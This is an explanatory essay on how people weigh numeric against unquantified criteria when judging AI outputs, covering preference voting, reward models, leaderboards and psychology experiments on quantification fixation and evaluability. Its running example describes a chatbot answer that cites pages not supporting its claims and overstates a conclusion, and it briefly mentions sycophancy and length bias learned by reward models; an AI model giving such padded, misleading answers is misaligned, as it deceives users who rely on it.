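# How quantified and unquantified criteria trade off when people judge AI outputs

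## How people judge AI outputs, and what it means for a criterion to be quantified

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, both paid raters and ordinary users, to judge which outputs are good. Most often, these people read two answers to the same question and pick one. Their choices help train later models and rank existing ones. The people who decide whether to release or adopt a model then see these rankings alongside test scores. At each stage, someone has to weigh criteria that come with a number, or that anyone could count, against criteria such as honesty and tone, which usually have no number.

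A homeowner might ask two chatbots whether a heat pump would cost less to run than the gas boiler in a draughty 1930s house. Answer A has 450 words under four headings, cites nine web pages and concludes that the heat pump will save money. Two of the nine pages are about heat pumps but do not support the sentences that cite them. Answer B has 140 words and two citations. Its main point is that the running cost depends on the house's heat loss and on local energy prices, neither of which the homeowner has supplied, and it advises getting a heat-loss survey before buying anything. A heating engineer would probably prefer B. But A's advantages are visible at a glance, while there is no unit for measuring B's candour about the missing facts or its good judgement about what to do next.

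*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that people tended to vote for longer answers and answers with more citations, even where the citations did not support the claims. This is a correlation, and voters saw no score or word count beside the answers. Still, it resembles a result from experimental psychology, in which people choosing between hotels, job candidates or charities tend to favour the option that wins on whichever criterion is given as a number. Whether the two findings are related depends on how people judge AI outputs and on what "quantified" means in each case.

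### From a vote to a score

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known public site for such comparisons. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before learning the models' names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the votes shape public leaderboards, and the company shares some of the feedback with model developers.

Paid raters do much the same in private. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the main variants. A user can give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a rater can score it from 1 to 5. More commonly, the rater compares two answers on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce each comparison to which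 answer won, discarding how much better it was. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a question with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

The resulting records (a question, two or more answers, and which one somebody preferred) are preference data. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. Miroyan and colleagues likewise treat a vote as a sign of what suited that user, who alone knows what they wanted from the question. When they had three experts judge 100 of the same pairs, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The votes therefore contain information, but also a lot of noise or honest disagreement.

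Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps:

1. People rank different outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to create a reward model, a second model that can assign a score to any output.
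4. The developer uses those scores to adjust the language model, so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. When developers do use a reward model, it is often a language model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the usual construction, in which the developer replaces a pretrained language model's final output layer with one that produces a single number.

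To get from votes to that number, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives the long heat-pump answer a score of 2.0 and the short one 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted share of voters who would choose the long answer is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69 in 100. If the scores were equal, it would be 50 in 100.

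The reward model is trained on the recorded votes. For each comparison, it incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that won. Here the penalty is 0.37 if the homeowner votes for A and 1.17 if the homeowner votes for B. The training software adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 10 to both scores leaves it at 69%, and a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

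A bare vote also doesn't record the rater's reasons. The homeowner may have chosen A for its citations, its headings or its confident conclusion, or because a heat-loss survey sounded like a nuisance, and the record would be the same in every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such a comparison does not uniquely determine how much the rater valued caution or concision. *Lecture 8*, teaching material from the website of Lambert's RLHF Book, lists what is compressed into the single reward: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

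### From a score to a release

The same formula can rank whole models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that Arena's operator published, implements the Bradley–Terry model with one score per AI model instead of one per answer. On November 18, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 422 models from 9,191,536 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,521. If the points follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a five-point lead means winning about 50.7% of the time, a narrow margin that the ranks alone don't show.

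Companies consider votes of this kind alongside other evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what its staff reviewed at the time before updating ChatGPT. They tested the candidate model on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and ran safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch. They also gave the model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Experienced staff talked to the model themselves, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", to get a sense of whether it was helpful and respectful. Decision-makers received much of this evidence as figures, but the vibe checks gave them staff members' impressions.

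A score can also serve as a formal threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities. Its staff define the level of capability at which misuse could occur and map that level to a measurable score on a suite of tasks. If a model scores below this threshold, they can argue that it needs no safeguards against that misuse.

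People outside the companies who choose a model for their own work may have little more than a public table to guide them. Arena's table lists each model's rating, median cost per task and price, but has no column for candour.

### Three things that "quantified" can mean

In these examples numbers enter at different places, and people in different roles see them.

A *quantified criterion* is a standard of judgement whose value the judge sees as a number. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, most of them with help from an AI fact-checking assistant. Some versions of the screen showed the assistant's verdict with a line such as "Model Confidence: low (65%)", quoted evidence and a written explanation. The assistant was run repeatedly, and the percentage was the share of validly formatted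 runs that reached the same verdict. A rater deciding how far to trust the assistant therefore had one quantified criterion, its confidence, and two unquantified ones, the quality of the evidence and of the reasoning. If the line had shown only "low", confidence would have been unquantified too. Cost per task in Arena's table is also quantified, so a buyer can compare $0.05 for Gemini 4 Carbon with $0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

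A *countable feature* is a property of the output that anybody could count but that judges normally see without a number attached, such as length or the number of citations. The homeowner sees a long answer, not the figure 450. The counting usually happens later, when an analyst wants to know what influenced the votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, measured the length of each answer, counted its headers, bold passages and list items, and adjusted the ranking for differences in these features, which it calls style control. The distinction from quantified criteria is not always sharp. If a chatbot numbers its citations from 1 to 9, the reader can see from the last marker how many there are.

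A *summary metric* combines many outputs or votes into one number, such as Arena's rating of 1,526 or the percentage of problems a model solves on a mathematics benchmark. The term describes how the number is produced, but whether the number is also a quantified criterion depends on who is looking at it. It is one for a manager who reads a model's Arena rating next to a colleague's written impressions. The rating describes a model, while an Arena voter judges a pair of answers, and it can't sway the voter through the models' names because Arena hides them until the vote is in.

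Star ratings and bar charts are harder to classify as quantified or unquantified. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) treated both as non-numeric in *Does counting change what counts?*, the main experimental work on choices where only one criterion has a number. Their hotel experiment compared a printed rating such as "5.0" with a row of star icons, and a hiring experiment compared "8/10" with a bar filled to 80%. They classed a grade of "93–97%" as numeric, although it is only a range, and the letter grade "A" as non-numeric. By this convention, a criterion is quantified if the judge sees a numeral, regardless of how precise the information is. The rule is workable, though slightly odd for stars, which are easy to count.

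When a rater gives an answer 4 out of 5 stars for honesty, the rater makes that judgement from words alone. Honesty becomes a quantified criterion only when someone else sees that 4 when choosing between answers.

The distinctions matter because the problems need different remedies. Hiding the confidence percentage can keep a rater from relying too heavily on "65%", and style control on a leaderboard can adjust for a preference for long answers, but neither would fix the other problem.

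### The inference from the laboratory to AI

The worry that human judgement of AI tilts towards whatever has a number rests on five premises.

1. When people choose between options that are better on different criteria, they give extra weight to a criterion because its values appear as numbers. Chang and colleagues call the resulting shift in choices quantification fixation.
2. The extra weight is an error. People who give it choose worse than they otherwise would, by their own priorities or by some outside standard.
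3. People who rate AI outputs face the same mixture of criteria with and without numbers, or else countable features such as length and citations act on them in the way that displayed numbers do.
4. Reward models learn the tilt from preference data, and training a language model against their scores enlarges it.
5. People who decide whether to release or adopt a model show the same tilt, towards benchmark scores and win rates and away from what testers and users report in words.

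Some of these premises could be true even if others are false. A reward model can learn a bias towards length from human votes whatever the psychological cause, so the account of training could be right even if displayed numbers have no special influence on people. Executives and buyers look at scores directly, so their decisions could favour quantified criteria even if no rater of single answers ever saw a number. And people might give a quantified criterion extra weight at every stage without making a mistake, if it really was more reliable.

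## Experiments on choices where only one criterion has a number

Chang and colleagues studied quantification fixation in 21 experiments with just over 23,000 participants, on decisions that ranged from booking a hotel to funding a park. Eight experiments are in their main paper and thirteen are in its appendix, *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*. They preregistered every experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Twenty of the experiments tested whether choices shifted, and one tested a rival explanation for the shift.

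### The same choice in two formats

In nearly all the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better on one of two criteria. Everybody saw the same two options. The researchers randomly chose which criterion each participant saw as a number and presented the other in words, as a row of icons, or as a partly filled bar.

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a room for a holiday with their partner. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half the participants read the ratings as numbers, 5.0 and 3.0, and saw the prices as rows of cash symbols, four for Luxe and one for Milton. The other half read the prices as numbers and saw the ratings as stars. Everyone knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for $100.

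When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of participants chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so how much people cared about comfort and cost should have been the same in both groups on average, and the gap of 18.6 percentage points reflects the format. Averaged over the two groups, participants chose the hotel that was better on the numeric criterion 59.3% of the time. That figure would have been 50% if the format had made no difference.

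Seven of the eight experiments in the main paper made this comparison, with the following results:

| Choice | Option counted | Share choosing it when its stronger criterion was the number | Share choosing it when its weaker criterion was the number | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Higher management grade, lower calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
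| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Paid hiring task | Higher maths score, lower angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Donation, in person | Higher accountability score, lower culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Donation, US sample | Higher accountability score, lower culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

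The intern and conference experiments address the objection that a row of cash symbols, as used in the hotel experiment, is an odd way to state a price. Participants choosing an intern saw one grade as a letter and the other as a percentage range, formats most people know from school. Participants choosing a conference site were told that a committee had scored two sites from 1 to 5 on transport connections and sustainability. A key that translated the scores into words, with 5 as "excellent" and 3 as "moderate", stayed visible while they chose. The shift persisted, so it doesn't depend on people being unsure what the words mean. However, someone who reads "moderate" instead of "3" still has the extra step of looking up the score.

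The format changed a net 12 to 30 choices in every 100. But in four of the seven experiments, the same option won in both groups. For example, more people chose the management student than the calculus student, whichever grade was given as a percentage. The format changed which option won only where opinion was already fairly evenly divided.

### What people choose when the formats match

A gap between two groups cannot show what people would have chosen if both criteria had appeared in the same format. The promotion experiment, with 2,000 participants, supplied that comparison. Participants acted as managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95% likelihood of advancing in the company and a 70% likelihood of staying, and the second had 80% and 90%. In words, the first engineer was "almost certain" to advance and "likely" to stay, and the instructions stated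 which percentage each phrase stood for. The researchers compared four formats:

| What appeared as a number | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither criterion | 32.7% |
| Both criteria | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

People shifted towards whichever criterion had the only number. Compared with the all-words version, the ambitious engineer's share was 11.5 points higher when only advancement had a number and 10.9 points lower when only retention did. Compared with the all-numbers version, it was 16.3 points higher and 6.1 points lower.

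Whether participants saw all words or all numbers mattered much less. Chang and colleagues found a difference of 4.8 points, and chance would produce one at least that large about 10% of the time if the two formats were equivalent (p = 0.10). Putting everything in numbers could still have a moderate effect of its own, because the 95% confidence interval in the *Supplementary Materials* runs from about one point in the opposite direction to nearly eleven points in the observed one.

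Still, this is the most informative of the experiments because it identifies the mismatch between formats as the cause of the shift. When a buyer compares two AI models on price and speed, both given as numbers, the choice resembles the all-numbers condition, and the experiment gives little reason to expect a shift. The mismatch arises when the buyer weighs a numerical price against a colleague's description of how the models handle difficult customers.

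### Choices with real consequences

Most participants made imaginary decisions, and people may be careless when nothing depends on the answer. In the paid hiring task, 1,000 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid survey work, "hired" one of two real workers. They earned $0.05 for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly, a bonus that could double their basic pay. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game, one as a number and the other as a bar. The shift was 12 points, the smallest in the table but still well beyond chance.

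The maths score was the better guide to trivia performance, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned less, an average of $0.26 against $0.28. The loss was small, but it shows that the shift can reduce people's earnings, which they had reason to care about.

In the donation experiments, participants chose which of two environmental charities would receive a real $1 donation. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored higher on accountability and finance (96% to 85%), while the Nature Conservancy scored higher on culture and community (93% to 88%). The shift was 15.3 points among 701 people at two university laboratories and a storefront research site in Chicago, and 30.1 points among 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population.

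Chang and colleagues also ran the charity choice on Facebook and Instagram, where an advertisement invited users, who did not know they were in an experiment, to vote on which charity should receive $1,000. The researchers hoped for 1,000 voters but had 236 after three weeks. The accountable charity won 48.3% of votes when accountability was shown as a number and 35.6% when culture was. This gap of 12.7 points narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The researchers count this among the 20 experiments that found the shift. Its size is similar to the others, but the test was too small to establish on its own that the shift occurs outside surveys.

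### Is it because numbers are easier to compare?

Chang and colleagues favour an explanation based on comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to tell how much two options differ on a criterion. People can easily see that 95% is 15 points more than 80%, but it is harder to judge the distance between "almost certain" and "a very good chance", even with a key. On this account, people rely more on differences they can grasp easily, which are usually differences between numbers.

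If that is right, awkward numbers should have less influence than easy ones. In the remaining experiment from the main paper, 2,000 people voted on which of two proposed parks a city should fund. One proposal promised more benefit to the community and the other was more efficient. Some participants saw the numeric scores as 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92, which a separate group had rated as much harder to use.

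With the easy numbers, 84.1% of people chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was, a gap of about 9 points in the usual direction. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, a gap of about 6 points in the opposite direction, so people were slightly less likely to choose a park when it won on the numeric criterion.

Chang and colleagues describe the effect as "attenuated" by the awkward fractions, which is too mild because the effect changed sign in these percentages. They tested the difference between the two gaps, which is almost 15 points and very unlikely to be chance, but they do not report a test of the reversal on its own. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the reversal could be real but is far from certain. With both kinds of number combined, the experiment found no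 significant shift towards the numeric criterion (1.7 points, p = 0.37).

The reversal would fit comparison fluency well. Two bars, one three-quarters full and the other one-quarter full, are probably easier to compare than 51/68 and 23/92. If people favour the criterion that is easiest to compare, they should favour the one with the bars. But a second version of the experiment did not reproduce the reversal. It used scores of 90/100 and 75/100, or the equivalent fractions 63/70 and 39/52, and the gap only narrowed, from about 34 points to 25. Both experiments support the claim that awkward numbers have less influence than easy ones, but only the first suggests that awkward numbers can have less influence than a picture.

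Neither experiment fully isolates ease of comparison. A score of 51/68 is also hard to interpret by itself, and it looks strange, which may make it seem less credible. The people who rated the fractions in advance judged whether each one was "weird" as well as whether it was difficult.

After making their choice, the 602 participants in the national donation experiment rated how good they were with numbers and how useful they found them (subjective numeracy). They also took a four-question test of their actual ability (objective numeracy). The shift was about 10 points larger for each additional point on the six-point subjective numeracy scale. Objective numeracy made no significant difference to the shift, with or without an adjustment for subjective numeracy.

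Chang and colleagues conclude that discomfort with numbers seems to protect people from the shift, but the data support only the weaker claim that people with this discomfort shift less. Among participants who felt uncomfortable with numbers but did well on the test, the estimated gap was still about 20 points, and the group was too small to show whether that was due to chance. The finding about ability is also fragile, because participants answered only 1.25 of the four questions correctly on average, and a test that short and difficult cannot separate people very finely. Numeracy was also not assigned at random, so people who like numbers may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust official scores.

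Two further experiments measured fluency directly. After choosing a conference site or an employee to promote, participants rated how easy the information on each criterion was to use, and how comfortable and confident they had felt using it. They gave higher ratings to the criterion shown as a number, and those who reported a bigger difference were more likely to choose the option that was better on that criterion. Adjusting for these ratings in a mediation analysis reduced the estimated shift from 29.5 points to 25.6 in the conference experiment, and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the promotion experiment.

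Reported fluency therefore accounts statistically for about 14% of the shift in one experiment and 18% in the other. Those shares may be too high, because participants gave the ratings after choosing, and someone who has just picked the better-connected site may decide in retrospect that the connection scores were easy to use. They may also be too low, if three survey questions crudely measure something people barely notice. Chang and colleagues think the effect probably has several causes, and acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate actual ease from the feeling of ease.

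An experiment without side-by-side choices further complicates the explanation. Its 1,000 participants each saw only one of the two hotels and said whether they would book it, a design psychologists call separate evaluation. When the rating was shown as a number, 72.4% were willing to book Luxe, compared with 40.2% when the price was. The shift can evidently occur without a second option, perhaps because people compared the hotel with the range of prices and ratings on the site. It did not occur for Milton. Milton's best feature was its $100 price, so showing the price as a number should have made it more attractive, but 45.4% would book it in that format and 49.6% when the rating was the number, a difference that was not significant. Some raters of AI outputs score answers one at a time, and the Luxe result suggests that this might not protect them from the effect.

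### Other explanations

A reader might take a number as a hint that a criterion is important, since someone bothered to measure it. To check this, Chang and colleagues showed 500 people the format in which they would learn about restaurants, with the values left blank, and asked whether cost or travel time mattered more. Of those who would see cost as a number, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who would see it as icons. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 10 points. The shift in the corresponding choice between restaurants was 26 points, so a change in stated importance is unlikely to explain it. People may still give a criterion more weight when choosing than when asked about it in the abstract.

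Memory is a weaker explanation, because participants could see all the values while choosing. When quizzed about the hotels afterwards, participants correctly recalled 93.3% of the numeric values and 91.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Better recall did not predict which hotel people chose, but more than four in five participants remembered both kinds of information equally well, so there was little variation with which to detect a link.

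A restaurant experiment tested whether the shift depends on numbers seeming more exact than they are. Some participants saw a single figure, such as $35 for a main course, and others saw a range, such as $25–$45. The shift was almost the same size in both groups, so it does not require false precision, although even a range may look more exact than a row of cash symbols. In another experiment, participants had to spend at least 10 seconds on the description before choosing, and the bars had tick marks at every ten units. The shift was still 27.6 points, so it does not require haste or hard-to-read graphics either.

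The possibility that people misjudge the size of the differences is harder to dismiss. If two bars look closer together than the values they represent, someone who cares equally about both criteria will lean towards the option that is better on the numeric one, even without giving that criterion extra weight. Chang and colleagues asked about 800 people to compare the difference between two numbers with an equal difference between two bars. Of these, 77.6% said the differences were the same, 15.6% thought the numbers were further apart, and 6.8% thought the bars were. Making this comparison first did not significantly reduce the shift towards the numeric criterion in the choice that followed.

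Other data in the *Supplementary Materials* are less reassuring. In most experiments, participants also stated what value they thought each picture or phrase represented. In the national donation experiment, the median participant read accountability bars of 96% and 85% as 93% and 85%, which reduced an 11-point lead to 8 points. In an experiment on used cars, participants read scores of 91 and 74 as 90 and 75. In the second promotion experiment, they took "almost certain" to mean 90% when it stood for 95%, and "likely" to mean 75% when it stood for 70%, which narrowed the difference between the employees by five points on both criteria.

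Chang and colleagues argue that such misreadings can't explain their results because participants read some values too high and others too low. But a trade-off depends on the difference between the two options, and where typical readings were wrong, that difference shrank more often than it grew. The three experiments just described also produced some of the largest shifts, of 30, 39 and 35 points. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because the shift also appeared with the hotel icons and the bars in the paid hiring task, which the typical participant read correctly. It may well have inflated some of the larger shifts, though, so the 12 to 19 points from those two experiments are a more cautious guide to the size of the effect.

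The researchers did not test whether people simply trust numbers more, a question they suggest for further work. An AI model's benchmark score may influence a manager because it is easy to compare with another score, or because it seems to come from a careful procedure. In the second case, making written reports easier to compare would do little to restore their influence.

### How close the experiments come to judging AI

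None of the experiments involved AI outputs. In AI work, they most resemble a choice between two models or answers where one criterion has a score and the other a verbal grade. Most real cases are more complex, with more than two criteria and often more than two options. Most participants were online survey workers who each made a single decision in a two- or three-minute task, usually for about $0.32. The researchers did not recruit professional managers or raters, who make similar judgements repeatedly and might learn to discount a number that has misled them before.

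A larger difference is that participants in the experiments were given an assessment of the criterion without a number. They saw how sustainable a conference site was, for example, as a word, a bar or a row of icons. Someone judging whether a chatbot's answer is honest has to read the answer and decide unaided. This could enlarge the shift, because the honesty of two answers is much harder to compare than the length of two bars. It could also reduce or reverse the shift, because a reader who catches one plain falsehood may stop caring about any score. The experiments don't show which effect is more likely.

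The experiments also did not directly test countable features such as length. Participants saw either a numeral or a substitute for one, never a long answer next to a short one. If ease of comparison is what matters, one could extrapolate that a difference in length between two answers might work like a number, since readers notice it immediately. Chang and colleagues make a related prediction, which they leave for others to test, that making non-numeric information easier to compare would weaken the shift.

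They also suggest that the effect might disappear or reverse when people find it distasteful to quantify something, as in moral decisions or choosing a romantic partner. Some judgements of AI, such as whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, may be similar. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *how numbers drive behavioral decision making*, Katy Milkman, one of the paper's four authors, said she had accepted that quantified information "really dominates" in trade-offs, at least "in our culture where numbers are so ever-present". The qualification about culture is sensible, but "dominates" is stronger than the results allow, since most participants often chose the same option in either format.

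All 21 experiments come from the same team, and there are no known replications by other researchers. Large projects that repeat published social-science experiments have confirmed only about half of the original findings, but preregistration, large samples and repeated success across different scenarios make this result more likely than most to replicate. There are also no known experiments that give language models these choices, though research on language models appears so quickly that one may well exist. Such an experiment would cost little and would matter because developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters.

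## Evaluability, compatibility and other explanations for uneven weights

Long before Chang and colleagues' experiments, psychologists knew that people can reverse their preferences when the task changes but the options don't. Most of the explanations they developed don't depend on whether a criterion appears as a number, and some predict that people will ignore numbers. The explanations also imply different remedies for anyone who asks people to judge AI outputs.

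### Criteria that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the intact one. The evidence for the difference between the separate offers was weak (p = 0.1), but the evidence that preferences shifted between the two formats was strong (p < 0.001).

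Hsee calls the two formats joint and separate evaluation, and explains the reversal by evaluability, which is how well a judge can tell whether a value is good or bad. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they all know that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the two dictionaries side by side shows them that 20,000 is better. Hsee hypothesizes that, compared with separate evaluation, joint evaluation gives more weight to criteria that are hard to judge alone, relative to those that are easy to judge alone.

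In this experiment, a short phrase about the cover outweighed the number of entries in separate evaluation. Quantification fixation would predict an advantage for the number in both formats. Evaluability can also shift weight between two numbers, a case where quantification fixation makes no prediction. Hsee asked another 112 students to set a salary for programmers who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

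*Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeated the hiring experiment with 896 Americans. In separate evaluation, participants rated the candidate with better grades about one step higher on a salary scale with $10,000 steps. In joint evaluation, the two candidates were practically level, so comparison removed the lead but did not reverse it. The original reversal was also uncertain, because the joint preference for the experienced candidate had a p-value of 0.1. It is safer to conclude that comparison gives more weight to the criterion that is hard to judge alone, and that whether this changes the winner depends on the options.

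Evaluability also depends on what the judge knows. Hsee asked 202 students about two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion and one that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All of them were told that less distortion means better sound. In separate evaluation, students told only this valued the 5-disc player at $212 and the 20-disc player at $256. The order reversed among students who also read that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. They valued the 5-disc player at $222 and the 20-disc player at $177.

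Hsee and colleagues tested the same idea with 294 students, who rated a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam:

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
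| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without context, the score made almost no difference. With only the average, students separated good scores from bad ones but drew few distinctions within each group. A manager who reads that a model scored 1,526 on an unfamiliar leaderboard, and sees no other scores, is in the same position as the students who had no context.

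*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends the idea to explain when people react to different values of something they care about. In the theory, this depends on three factors. Mode is whether people judge options jointly or separately. Knowledge is what they know about the typical, best and worst values. Nature is whether people have an innate sense of what is good or bad on that criterion, as they do for room temperature but not for the size of a diamond. People probably don't need a comparison to judge an insulting reply from a chatbot either, but they have no innate sense of how many citations an answer should have.

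Evaluability doesn't fully explain quantification fixation. Participants in Chang and colleagues' hotel experiment knew the range of prices and ratings, so they could tell good from bad in either format, but the format still shifted their choices. Evaluability is whether people can tell that a rating of 5.0 is good, while comparison fluency is how easily they can tell how far 5.0 is from 3.0.

### What comparison does to the judgement of AI answers

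Raters usually see AI answers side by side, so evaluability predicts that they will give extra weight to criteria that are hard to judge from one answer alone. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) review earlier experiments and observe that the criterion that requires comparison is "almost always quantitative". For example, a rater might make nothing of an unfamiliar accuracy score on a single answer but would easily notice a small difference between the scores of two answers.

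Comparing answers can also give more weight to a criterion that has no number. A homeowner who reads only the long heat-pump answer may never notice that it leaves out the house's heat loss. The short answer includes heat loss, so reading both exposes the omission and should raise the weight of candour. Tone may lose weight in a comparison if a curt reply is irritating by itself but its better content becomes clear next to a friendlier one.

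How easy candour is to judge depends on the failure. Hsee and colleagues note that yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a vase is broken, are often easy to judge without a comparison. Whether an answer contains a lie that the reader recognizes is one such criterion. It is much harder to judge whether "probably" was too confident a word, and comparing the answer with a second one helps only if the second handles the uncertainty differently.

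People who evaluate AI professionally disagree on whether comparing outputs helps. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), one practitioner found it easier to write a criterion for comparing two summaries, because the "goodness" of a summary is so abstract. Another preferred to assess each output against a written standard, since a ranking of several bad outputs still puts one of them first. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that preferences became inconsistent when two models' outputs were very similar. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) concludes that pairwise comparison amplifies biased preferences in language models acting as judges, but people may not share this bias.

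Most chatbot users read only one answer. A rater comparing two may choose one for an advantage that an ordinary user would never notice, and overlook a tone that would bother the user every time. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the uglier pair for its slightly better sound. At home the shopper can't hear the difference but has to look at the speakers every day.

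### When the response itself favours one criterion

Other explanations concern the task people are given, such as choosing between options or pricing them. According to the scale compatibility principle, a criterion gets more weight when it is in the same units as the response. The best-known evidence comes from gambles that Lichtenstein and Slovic studied in 1971. People often choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, but ask for more money when selling the gamble with the large prize. Setting a price draws attention to the prize because both are amounts of money.

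Compatibility therefore can't explain why numbers gain weight when people only pick an option, as they did in most of Chang and colleagues' experiments. It does predict that a rater who scores an answer out of 100 will give more weight to a displayed accuracy score out of 100 than a rater who only picks the better answer will.

The prominence effect concerns the importance of the criteria. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), had people consider two candidates for a job as a production engineer:

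| | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most people who chose between the two candidates picked A, who had the higher technical score, apparently the more important criterion for the job. Others did a matching task, in which one score was missing and they filled in the value that would make the candidates equally attractive. Someone who thinks A would need a technical score of 92 to equal B must prefer B, since A's actual score is 86. The typical answers implied a preference for B.

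The prominence principle states that the more important criterion gets more weight in choice than in matching. When this was tested, both criteria were scored in numbers, so the effect did not come from the difference in format that produces quantification fixation. By this principle, raters voting between two AI answers should favour the criterion they consider more important, whether or not it is quantified. If that criterion is honesty, having raters choose could keep a quantified criterion from drawing weight away from it.

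Lemli and Landy had people judge whether it was more ethical to fund a cancer programme with a higher survival rate or one that spared patients a painful or distressing symptom. People favoured the programme with the higher survival rate in 60% of judgements when they chose or rated, and in 85% when they did the matching task. A comprehension check removed 102 of the 251 participants. Given the study's design, most of those removed must have been in the matching group, and the people who remained in that group may have been unusually comfortable with numbers. However, the pattern also appeared in a second study, in which the same people did the matching task and one of the other tasks about two weeks apart.

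Lemli and Landy found that people favour words over numbers when choosing, while Chang and colleagues found that they favour numbers. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Lemli and Landy kept the survival rate as a number and changed the task, whereas Chang and colleagues kept the task and changed the format. A survival rate could easily count for less in choice than in matching, and still count for more in choice than it would if it were expressed in words.

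People can also favour different options when they choose than when they rate. Hsee and colleagues describe work by Nowlis and Simonson in which people saw several microwave ovens together. Those who chose one tended to favour cheap models, such as a $139 Goldstar, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson's explanation is that choosing gives more weight to criteria that are easy to compare, such as price, while rating gives more weight to criteria that are meaningful on their own, such as brand. This suggests that people could give trustworthiness more weight when rating two AI answers than when choosing between them. If the rating is a number, though, compatibility would increase the weight of the displayed score, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

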